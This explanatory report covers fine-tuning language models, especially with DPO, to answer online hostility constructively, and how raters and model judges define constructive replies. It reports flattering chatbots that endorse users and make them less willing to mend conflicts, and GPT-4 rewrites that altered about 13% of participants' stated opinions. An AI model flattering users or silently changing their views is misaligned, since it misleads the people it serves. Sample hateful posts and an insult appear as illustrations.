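# Tuning language models to calm hostile online exchanges, and who decides which replies are constructive

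## Hostile exchanges online and the replies a model can give

Tuning for de-escalation means training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer online hostility in ways that reduce conflict. Developers collect pairs of replies to hostile messages, in which someone has judged one reply constructive and the other provocative. They then adjust the model until it tends to write constructive replies. The idea draws on computer science, the study of hate speech and the older craft of mediating disputes.

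In 2023, nearly half of young internet users in EU countries reported encountering hostile or degrading messages online, according to Eurostat figures cited in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026). Platforms have mostly dealt with such messages by deleting them or punishing their authors, though Meta announced in early 2025 that it would moderate less. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Moderation to Mediation* that deleting a hostile post can leave the quarrel behind it unresolved, so the hostility comes back. A reply leaves the post up and is meant to influence what people write next.

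### Flame wars and one-sided hate

A hostile exchange is an online conversation in which at least one participant attacks a person or a group. Some are flame wars, which Li and colleagues describe as disagreements that descend into personal attacks. In their account, something triggers the fight, each side answers anger with more anger, and both become more fixed in their positions. To collect examples, they took Reddit threads on subjects from parenting to atheism and had a language model identify the two users who fought most in each thread.

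In one-sided hate, by contrast, someone attacks a group of people, the target, who may not be in the conversation. From here on, this report uses an invented thread as its example. A user writes on a town's community page: "Immigrants in this town should go home. They get all the council houses."

Reply A is conciliatory: "People here are worried about housing, and the families who've moved here are worried about whether they're welcome. Both deserve a hearing. What has it been like for you?" Reply B is firm: "Telling people to leave because of where they were born is prejudice. It's also wrong about the houses. Nine in ten council tenants here were born in this country." This example assumes the figure is right. Reply C is an insult: "You're a thick little bigot and nobody would miss you if you left instead."

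Reply A would suit a flame war in which two neighbours had traded insults about housing for twenty messages. Both would have a grievance and both would have behaved badly, so acknowledging both would be fair. On the community page, only one person has attacked anyone. Acknowledging worries on both sides there comes close to treating the presence of immigrants as something reasonable neighbours can disagree about, and an immigrant who reads the page may conclude that nobody objected to the attack. Reply A may still be the most likely to keep the poster talking, so whether to use it depends on whether the reply is meant for the poster or for other people reading the page.

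Researchers call replies that challenge hateful or abusive posts counterspeech, an alternative to removing the posts. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) reviews 90 papers on the subject. Counterspeakers may hope to change the poster's mind, keep bystanders from adopting the poster's view, or show the target some support. Bystanders are the most common audience. The review also gives sample replies to a post accusing immigrants of stealing the country's resources. In one, the writer sympathises with the poster as a fellow Briton for whom life is hard, then denies that immigrants are to blame for unemployment. In another, the writer tells the poster to stop using racist slurs. Reply A resembles the sympathetic reply without the denial, so it barely counts as counterspeech. Reply B combines a denunciation with a fact.

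The word "empathy" can mean either care for the speaker or solidarity with victims. Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, sorted 25 ways of answering toxic posts into five groups and put these two in separate groups. They complain that papers on empathy often don't make clear which one the researchers tested. A finding that "empathetic" replies work could therefore support reply A or a reply much closer to B.

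Most definitions of counterspeech in the literature exclude aggressive replies like reply C, but some researchers who classified real comments on Twitter and YouTube added a category for hostile counterspeech because people do write it. An insult like reply C also gives the poster something to retaliate against, which can turn one-sided hate into a flame war.

### Four roles for a model

A model can post replies itself, through a bot account that answers hateful posts in public. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) studies such bots, particularly their influence on bystanders, and began by drawing 20 reply strategies from earlier research. The case for automating this work is partly humane. Chung and colleagues note that good counterspeech takes time and expertise, and that long exposure to abuse wears down the people who write it.

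A model can also mediate between two users. Li and colleagues divide this work into judging and steering. When judging, the model reads the thread and identifies unfair claims, emotional triggers and where the quarrel got worse. When steering, it writes a message that acknowledges the participants' concerns and turns them back to what they disagree about. A mediator has obligations to both parties, so the role suits flame wars better than the community page, where the target has made no demand and started no dispute.

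A model can also rewrite a person's draft without appearing in the exchange itself. Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, tested this with participants from India and the United States, who wrote comments on homophobic and Islamophobic threads. Some of them could ask a language model to make their draft more constructive, then accept the new version, edit it, reject it or ask for another. The danger is that the person remains the author of a comment that may misstate their views. The model often distorted what participants thought, especially when their opinion lay between the two extremes. If a resident angrily drafts reply C and the model returns reply A, the comment is calmer but may no longer express the resident's opinion.

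In the remaining role, the model is a private adviser to an upset user who describes a quarrel, and the other party never sees the conversation. In *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) wrote instructions for an assistant in this role. The assistant should attend to the user's feelings, avoid blaming people or guessing at their motives, and ask questions before it gives advice. They took these rules from Nonviolent Communication, an established method for reducing conflict between people, and tested them on simulated users.

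In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some used a version that endorsed whatever they had done, and others used a version that did not. People who talked to the flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. The experiment measured only what people said they would do, so it does not establish that fewer of them apologised. It does show that the reply a user likes can differ from the reply that helps to end a quarrel. This matters well beyond private advice because developers often train models on users' ratings.

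### What counts as constructive

Raters who judge how constructive a reply is usually look for some mix of relevance, reasons, respect and openness to other views. Researchers define constructiveness differently, and whether reply A or reply B ranks higher depends on which definition they adopt.

The best-known definition of constructiveness comes from Varada Kolhatkar and Maite Taboada, who asked internet users what made a news comment constructive. Based on the answers, they defined a constructive comment as one that aims at civil dialogue, stays relevant to the article, addresses specific points with appropriate evidence, and is not there merely to provoke. *Constructive Language in News Comments* (Kolhatkar and Taboada, 2017) reported that toxicity was nearly as common among the constructive comments in their data (about 18%) as among the others (21%).

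*Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020) supports this on a larger scale. Crowd workers judged 12,000 comments from a Canadian newspaper, first ticking off features such as evidence, sarcasm or disrespect, and then giving an overall verdict. Substance affected the verdict more than courtesy did. In a statistical model that predicted the verdict from these features, "unsubstantial" counted against a comment about three times as much as "does not respect the views of others" or "provocative". The strongest positive sign was that the comment encouraged dialogue. Toxicity scores had almost no relation to constructiveness (a correlation of −0.02), though the newspaper had already removed the worst abuse. Reply B's figure on council tenants is the kind of evidence this definition calls for. Reply A has no evidence, but it ends with a question, which may encourage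 dialogue.

The workers also tended to find a comment constructive when they agreed with it, with a correlation of 0.56, which is worrying for anyone who wants raters to judge replies about immigration. However, when one worker agreed with a comment's view and another disagreed, they still gave the same verdict on its constructiveness 81% of the time. A professional moderator who checked 100 of the comments agreed with the crowd on 87. One of the comments they disagreed on was "Any kind of segregation is abhorrent and cannot be accepted." The crowd called it constructive, but she did not because it offered no solution and left no room for other views. Much the same objection could be made to the first sentence of reply B.

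Google's Jigsaw unit, whose Perspective software scores comments automatically, uses a similar but stricter standard. According to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024), a constructive comment makes specific or well-reasoned points "without disrespect or provocation". If a reply called the poster's remark prejudice, the poster would probably find that provocative, but an immigrant in the town might consider it a plain description.

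Other scholars start from deliberation, the ideal of citizens reasoning together toward a decision. The review *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue* lists "constructive" as a quality separate from "civil" and "rational", alongside equality and the common good. A courteous, well-argued comment might therefore still not be constructive if it does not move the discussion toward agreement. Friess and Eilders (2015) surveyed this field in *A Systematic Review of Online Deliberation Research*, and Shahid and colleagues summarise their definition of constructive deliberation as finding common ground and proposing new solutions. Reply A does better than Reply B at finding common ground.

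Neither offers a solution, and most comments don't either. Esau, Friess and Eilders (2016), in *Design Matters!*, coded 1,801 comments on German news stories about the refugee crisis and the war in Syria, and counted a comment as constructive if it contained something like a proposed solution. They found 90% of the comments respectful and 6% constructive. Crowd workers in the Canadian project judged more than half of the comments constructive. The two projects covered different comments in different countries, but much of the gap must come from how they defined "constructive".

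Researchers can also judge an exchange by its outcome instead of its wording. In *I Beg to Differ*, De Kock and Vlachos (2021) gathered 7,425 disputes between Wikipedia editors, plus another 201 that the editors had taken to a volunteer mediator, and labelled those 201 unconstructive. They admit that this is a rough measure. Some editors don't know that mediation exists or don't bother with it, and when the researchers read 35 disputes themselves, their judgment matched the label in 25. The problem would be worse on a community page, where a thread that went quiet because the immigrants had stopped reading it would look like a resolved dispute.

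Dencker and colleagues wrote their definition of a constructive comment with hate speech in mind, and it favours reply B. It covers comments that show disapproval of hate, side with or comfort its victims, or call for more respectful debate. An accusation of racism qualifies only if it comes with reasons. Their raters found the definition hard to apply to tweets about American politics. Agreement on constructiveness was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, compared with 0.71 among the crowd workers who judged newspaper comments.

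Of these labels, only the Wikipedia one depends on what people wrote next. De-escalation also depends on it, because it is a fall in hostility over the later turns of a conversation, which a polite reply may or may not bring about. Sun and colleagues score it by comparing the user's state at the end of a conversation with the state at the start. The scale runs from −2 for new hostility or a refusal to go on, through 0 for the same grievances repeated, to +2 for a user who has calmed down or begun to work on the problem. The tone of the assistant's answers does not affect the score, so reply A fails if the poster comes back angrier, even if the reply is kind.

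### Raters, preference pairs and fine-tuning

A language model first learns from a large amount of text by predicting what comes next. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training that changes how the model behaves. In the simplest form, called supervised fine-tuning, developers supply good replies and the model learns to imitate them, but nothing in the data marks what to avoid.

A preference pair consists of two replies to the same message, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training makes replies like the chosen one more likely relative to replies like the rejected one, and direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to do this. The rater who chooses between the replies may be a crowd worker, a student, a member of the group under attack, or another language model, which researchers then call an LLM judge. Jigsaw's raters instead mark single comments yes or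 no, with three to ten raters per comment, and the label is the share who said yes. If six out of ten raters found reply B constructive, its label is 0.6, but a developer can't tell from the label whether the other four were immigrants or people who want immigrants gone.

On the invented thread, nearly any rater would prefer both A and B to C, and such pairs teach a model not to insult people. A pair that sets A against B teaches it whether to soothe the poster or stand up for the target, and the answer depends on the rater and on the definition in the rater's instructions. Crowd workers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia rated the newspaper comments. Five Danish political science students, aged 20 to 25, rated the tweets about American politics. A model trained on such judgments would apply them to conversations that none of these people had seen, including ones on platforms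 with quite different norms of argument.

Anyone who tunes a model this way therefore has to find out whether tuning toward replies like A reduces conflict, and who decided that A is better than B.

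## How preference tuning learns from a constructive and a provocative reply

Suppose a rater compares two replies from the community page and marks the conciliatory one, reply A, as chosen and the insult, reply C, as rejected. Direct preference optimization turns that judgment into a loss, a number that is high when the model favors the rejected reply. Training then adjusts the model to lower it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived this loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), starting from an older method that needed a second model to score replies.

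### From a rater's choice to a loss

The derivation starts from a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every reply has a hidden score, and the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If x is the hostile message and r(x, A) is the score of reply A, the probability that the rater chooses A over C is

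$$P(A \succ C \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,C)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,C)\big)$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. When z is the difference between two replies' scores, equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to estimate these scores from raters' choices. They then tune the language model to write replies that score highly. The reward model is only accurate on text like the text it learned from, so developers also penalize the language model for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model answers message x with reply y. The aim is to maximize

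$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the tuned model's replies. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over those replies. The divergence is zero when the tuned and reference models assign the same probabilities to replies, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

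This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Both terms are averages over the same replies, so they combine into a single average of r − β log(π/π_ref). This equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best model. Its probability for each reply is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reply's score. With β = 0.1, this factor is about 2.7 times larger for a reply that scores 0.1 higher than another.

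Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible reply to the message, which makes it impractical to compute. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A and C answer the same message, so the term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. Only probabilities that the two models can report are left. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* and penalizing it for giving a low probability to the rater's actual choice produces the DPO loss:

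$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(C \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C \mid x)}\right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the margin. There is no longer a separate reward model, because each reply is scored by how much training has raised or lowered its probability.

The gradient of the loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen reply up and that of the rejected reply down. The push is strongest when the model ranks the pair wrongly and weakens as the margin grows. Its weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.12 once the margin reaches 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

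The DPO loss uses only which reply raters preferred, not how strongly they preferred it. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that raters may find one reply slightly better than another or find the other one toxic, and DPO treats both cases alike. They subtract an offset from the margin between the two replies, so that a stronger preference requires a larger margin. DPO also assumes that all raters share the same preferences, which often biases the model toward the majority, according to Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

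### When the chosen reply becomes less likely

In this example, reply A is chosen, reply C is rejected, and β = 0.1. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. The table shows two ways training could then go. It lists the natural logarithm of the probability of each whole reply.

| | Change in A's log-probability | Change in C's log-probability | Margin | Loss |
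|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A rises, C falls | +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Both fall | −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.127 |

In the middle row, the margin is 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2, and reply A is about 148 times as likely as before. In the bottom row, the margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 25) = 2, but reply A is only about 1/148 as likely as before. The loss is the same in both rows because it depends only on the gap between the changes in the two replies' log probabilities.

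Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the pattern in the bottom row likelihood displacement. A model's probabilities for all possible replies add up to 1, so whatever A and C lose must go to other replies. This does little harm if those are conciliatory replies with slightly different wording, but the probability can also go to replies with the opposite meaning.

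The first demonstration trained models on a single prompt that asked for a one-word answer on whether they agreed with a statement. When a small model, OLMo-1B, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, so raising one while lowering the other mostly cancels out. The remaining update follows the difference between their representations, which can favour quite unrelated words.

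The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They had the model write two answers to each request and marked refusals as better than compliant answers. The model was already fairly cautious, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training on these pairs cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most in the model's internal representations prevented the drop.

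Razin and colleagues add that displacement may often be harmless in ordinary instruction tuning, where DPO has generally improved models. But *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both replies toward zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists displacement as a critical weakness of direct methods and also links it to pairs of similar replies.

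On this account, training a model to prefer A to C is fairly safe, since a conciliatory paragraph and an insult have little in common. Pairing A with B would probably be riskier, because both are calm, about housing, and 29 words long.

But using an insult as the rejected reply brings a different risk. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a "squeezing effect" that can make even the desired replies less likely if DPO runs for too long on replies that the model did not write itself. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes the harm to rejected replies that are already very improbable. Making them even less likely teaches the model almost nothing about the preference, but it also takes probability away from other replies and concentrates it on a few. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, calls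 such rejected replies "easy negatives". Reply C is an easy negative for any chatbot that already avoids insulting people.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, finds that the effect weakens when the model might plausibly produce the rejected reply. One remedy is to let the model write the rejected replies. The thesis tests another, which is to make the existing rejected replies more probable before DPO begins. For reply C, that would mean first teaching the model to insult people, so a developer would have good reason to look for a better rejected reply instead.

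### What an easy rejected reply leaves open

A preference for A over C gives no information about the contested choice between A and B. Suppose two groups of raters differ only in how they value B. For the first group, A has a score of 2, B has 1 and C has 0. For the second, B has a score of 3 and the other scores are the same. Both groups choose A over C 88% of the time, but the first prefers A to B 73% of the time, and the second prefers B to A equally often. A developer who collects only comparisons of A with C cannot tell which group did the rating.

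Adding the pair B over C links A and B through C, but that isn't enough to compare them if C is an insult that always loses. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) sets out the basic condition for comparable scores, which is that the comparisons connect all the items. Estimating the scores from actual choices also requires what *ResponseRank* (2025) calls a "strongly connected" graph, in which a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If C never wins, no chain leads from it to A or B, so its score can fall without limit and the gap between A and B stays undetermined. C would have to beat both A and B at least once, and their ranking would then depend on the few raters who preferred an insult.

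Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that if a good reply is missing from the comparisons, the DPO loss has no gradient signal that would make it more likely. In their theorem, the missing reply's probability stays exactly the same. In practice, the same network produces all the replies, so training on a comparison between two other replies will change the missing reply's probability somewhat, but no rater has chosen the direction.

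That depends on which difference between A and C the model learns. Reply C contains abuse and also passes judgment on the poster. If the model learns to avoid abuse, reply B is unaffected, but if it learns to avoid passing judgment, B becomes less likely too, because B calls the post prejudice. The pair fits both lessons equally well. Even if a town's raters had only ever rejected insults, their model could learn never to tell anyone they are being prejudiced.

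Training on easy pairs can still make a model less toxic. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had a small model without safety training write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then paired the least toxic reply, as the preferred one, with the most toxic, as the rejected one. After DPO, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%. The run used a single random seed and 100 test comments, and the same classifier picked the training pairs and graded the result. A model can score well on that test by learning only to avoid insults.

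Using a harder rejected reply may not fix this, because the evidence on how much rejected replies matter is mixed. Pan and colleagues sorted replies to general prompts into five tiers of quality and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. They measured how often each version's answers beat a baseline on a test that corrects for length.

Raising the chosen replies from low to best quality increased the score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected replies were the worst ones. When the chosen replies were the best ones, varying the rejected replies from worst to high quality moved the score only between 36.5 and 33.6. On this evidence, developers should focus on writing good chosen replies. However, an automatic reward model assigned the quality tiers on a single scale, and people do not all judge A and B on the same scale.

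*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the DPO gradient into the part that comes from the chosen reply and the part that comes from the rejected one. The chosen part accounted for most of the model's movement toward its targets on familiar material. The rejected part had a visible effect later in training, on material unlike the training data. If that holds for hostile exchanges, the choice of rejected reply would matter most in conversations that no rater saw, such as those on a platform where people argue differently.

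### Length and politeness as stand-ins for constructiveness

Pan and colleagues also work out which model DPO would produce if training could reduce the loss as far as possible:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π_w and π_l are the probabilities of finding reply y among the chosen and the rejected replies, and the formula assumes that the two are drawn independently. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a reply twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected would become about a thousand times more likely relative to a reply equally common in both. Real training stops well short of this, but it still favors whatever is more common among the chosen replies, whether or not the raters cared about it.

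Length is the best-studied example. Reply A is about twice as long as reply C, so training on many such pairs rewards length along with courtesy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO encourages wordiness whenever the chosen replies are systematically longer. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on preferences labelled by GPT-4o wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on pairs labelled by the simpler rule of always choosing the larger model's answer.

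*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO cut a model's answers to about 15 words when the chosen answers followed a short template. Many of the long rejected answers were correct, so training the model against them also made it less likely to give reasons. A dataset that rejected long, angry, well-evidenced tirades could likewise teach a model meant to answer hostility to give fewer reasons, even though giving reasons is part of most definitions of constructiveness.

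*compar:IA* (2026), on a French government site where the public compares chatbots, warns that some voters may rely on length, tone or formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of the five LLM judges tested favoured answers padded with filler, while Claude marked them down slightly. Newer reward models can overcorrect and penalize long answers, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also describes a bias toward vague answers, which make broad statements that touch on several points without addressing any of them. Reply A could be called vague for saying that "both deserve a hearing", but Reply B could not, because it gives a figure on council tenants.

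Checking the dataset for a link between length and preference may not be enough to rule out length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that DPO's implicit scores track length only weakly on the original pairs but substantially on replies the trained model writes. It mainly argues that correcting for one bias can shift optimization pressure onto another.

A model can learn politeness instead of constructiveness in the same way. If every chosen reply is polite and every rejected one is rude, politeness predicts the label perfectly, so the model can reduce the loss without learning anything else. A model that learned only politeness would miss most of what the raters of the Canadian newspaper comments valued.

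A model tuned on such preferences may not learn politeness in general. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores implicit in a DPO-style model with those of a separate reward model trained on the same data. The implicit scores depended more on a reply's particular words and usually ranked paraphrased or translated replies less accurately. They did about as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. For hostile exchanges, the weakness with translation is the greater worry, since a model that has learned to avoid English insults may not recognize the same insults in Hindi.

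One natural remedy is to match the replies in a pair on length and tone, so that they differ only in substance. A developer might reject "I hear you, and thank you for sharing how you feel" and choose an equally courteous reply that gives the housing figures. Such pairs provide information about substance that easy pairs lack. However, their replies are also more similar, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues saw displacement under that condition. Developers who use these pairs should therefore check that the chosen replies have actually become more likely.

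### What DPO changes inside the model

Earlier research had suggested that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by lowering the activations of a few "toxic neurons". Each neuron has an activation, which measures how strongly the current text triggers it, and a direction in which it pushes the model's next words. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation in GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

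To find the toxic directions, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, on about 560,000 comments labelled toxic or not. They defined the toxic neurons in each model as the 256 whose direction was closest to the probe's. They also trained each model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. Then they set only the toxic neurons in the original model to their post-DPO activations and measured how toxic its continuations were for 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse.

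This patching reproduced about 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. It would have reproduced most of the effect if the earlier explanation were complete.

Yang and colleagues propose instead that DPO works through small shifts in activation across all the neurons in these layers. After training, a little over half of the neurons push less toward toxicity and the rest push more, with a net reduction. Those that push less fall into four groups, depending on whether a neuron's direction is toxic or anti-toxic and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups cut toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models.

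They then tested the idea without preference pairs by raising or lowering the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, depending on the neuron's direction and sign. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, though scores fell somewhat on a measure of how well the models reproduced Wikipedia sentences.

They conclude that DPO only thinly masks a model's capacity for abuse, so that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring it back. The experiment did not test that directly, and it concerns a narrow kind of toxicity. The words closest to the probe's direction are mostly obscenities, and the post on the community page contains none. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that hate speech and abusive language may lie along different directions. When they looked at several directions at once in GPT-2, they found that a neuron could be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

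### What the loss leaves out

The DPO loss uses the hostile message, the two replies and the rater's choice between them, but not what the poster writes next. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated their models in much the same way, by asking GPT-4, and people in a smaller study, which of two texts was better. The models' summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the older method at its best.

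A developer could define the chosen reply as the one after which hostility fell, and the same equations would still work. But someone would first have to observe how posters, targets and bystanders reacted to each reply, because the equations can't provide that data. Training could bring a model's loss on preferring A over C close to zero even if the poster grew angrier with every message and the immigrants on the page stopped reading.

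## Rating experiments: what people and models call constructive

Before a developer can train a model on a pair of replies, someone has to choose between them. Rating experiments test how much that choice depends on who makes it. Researchers show similar replies to people from different countries, or to people and language models, and compare their judgments.

### Logical and dialectical comments in India and the United States

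Shahid and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles the choice between reply A and reply B. They recruited 51 people in the United States and 52 in India through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person read a homophobic or Islamophobic Reddit thread in English, then picked the more constructive comment in each of four pairs. Four people failed an attention check, and excluding them left 396 choices.

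GPT-4 wrote all the comments. In each pair, the "logical" comment took a clear position and backed it with claims and examples, while the "dialectical" comment acknowledged opposing views and looked for a middle way. For an American thread hostile to gay people, the logical comment cited legal restrictions, such as bans on gender-affirming care, as evidence that LGBTQ people have real grievances. The dialectical comment said that some people find the campaign for LGBTQ rights too forceful, others find it necessary, and the key may be "balancing personal freedoms with respectful dialogue". Reply B is closer to the logical style and reply A to the dialectical one.

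Earlier research in cross-cultural psychology, mostly on face-to-face disputes and long essays, found that people in individualistic countries such as the United States prefer logical arguments, while people in collectivist countries such as India prefer dialectical ones, which balance different views. Shahid and colleagues expected Americans to choose the dialectical comment about 40% of the time, based on a 1997 dissertation by the psychologist Kaiping Peng. Americans chose it 73% of the time and Indians 65%, for an overall figure of 68%. Americans seem to have liked the dialectical style slightly more than Indians did, but with about 200 choices per country, the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

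The researchers gave GPT-4 the same task, and it chose the dialectical comment in 84% of 454 pairs, a larger majority than among the human raters. Its reasons also differed. People ticked about three reasons for each choice, most often that the comment offered solutions (23% of all reasons ticked) or used better logic and facts (21%). Politeness and balance made up 18% each. For GPT-4, balance made up 25% and politeness 24%. These differences are small, but a model that labels thousands of preference pairs would give the same extra weight to balance and politeness in all of them.

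The instructions to GPT-4 may explain why people mostly rejected the logical comments even though they put logic near the top of their reasons. The instructions specified "assertive, direct" logical comments and "indirect" dialectical ones, and the logical comments contained nearly five times as many expressions of certainty, such as "undoubtedly". In one Indian pair, GPT-4 was supposed to write both comments from the viewpoint of someone critical of Islam. Its logical comment demanded that Islamic society reform itself, while its dialectical comment included the line "Rather than being anti-Muslim, we should be anti-extremism." A rater might prefer the second because it is kinder to Muslims, regardless of its style of argument.

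### Language models as judges

GPT-4 is now an old model, but the gap between human and model judges also appears in newer work. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 publicly downloadable models as judges of 1,400 human-written replies to hate speech. Five experts had already scored the replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and whether someone could post them without editing.

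Agreement between a model's scores and the experts' never rose above 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some models ranked the replies in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of up to 0.43, even though their scores didn't match. No model did better than random scoring at judging whether a reply was fit to post, which was the closest measure to an overall verdict.

The models did only a little better when they chose between two replies to the same post, as a rater does for DPO. The best agreement with the experts was 0.25, for Qwen 2.5 72B judging coherence. When the researchers had this model score each reply separately and then ranked the two by score, agreement rose to 0.35. A developer who needs preference pairs might therefore do better to derive them from separate scores. But this wouldn't work with several of the models, which gave every reply the same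 score.

The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. When OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B compared replies for coherence, their agreement was 0.76, while OLMo's agreement with the experts was 0.21. A developer who used several such models as a panel could easily mistake a shared bias for reliability.

The 12 models date from late 2023 to early 2025. Alali and colleagues left out closed models, although earlier research on the same replies had found GPT-4 much closer to the experts than the open models were. The researchers inferred the experts' preferences from their scores instead of having them compare replies directly, and about half of the pairs were ties. The scoring scheme also treats a less aggressive reply as better, which could count against reply B for calling the post prejudice.

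### Rewrites that raise ratings and change opinions

In the co-writing half of their study, Shahid and colleagues had another 103 people write comments on the same kinds of thread, either alone or with GPT-4 rewriting their drafts. Then 157 others compared the comments without knowing who had written them. They preferred comments written entirely by GPT-4 to human ones in 74% of pairs, and co-written comments to human ones in 64%. They had no clear preference between GPT-4's comments and the co-written ones.

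Indian raters preferred GPT-4's comments to human ones in 69% of pairs, and American raters did in 81%. They preferred co-written comments to human ones in 66% and 62% of pairs, respectively. Length may have helped GPT-4's own comments, which were about ten words longer than the human ones, but the co-written comments were no longer than the ones people wrote alone.

The rewrites were more positive than the drafts and scored lower for toxicity. Their score on the SMOG index also rose, from about 6 to about 15. The index estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, though Shahid and colleagues treat the rise as a sign of better wording. The index is unreliable on texts this short, but so large a rise suggests that GPT-4 made the comments sound more educated, and raters may have rewarded that. Some participants complained of "HR-sounding language".

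The researchers read the rewrites and found that 12, or about 13%, changed the writer's opinion. One Indian participant's comment supported respecting LGBTQ people and protecting their rights but opposed legalising same-sex marriage. GPT-4's rewrite supported legalising it. Another participant had called Muslims "hardcore", which GPT-4 changed to "deep-seated religious commitment". A moderator might be glad that "hardcore" was removed, but other readers would see a compliment the writer never intended.

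One Muslim participant replying to an Islamophobic thread accepted GPT-4's neutral wording because they suspected their own views were "too biased to meet the appropriate criteria". Here the tool softened the words of someone the thread attacked.

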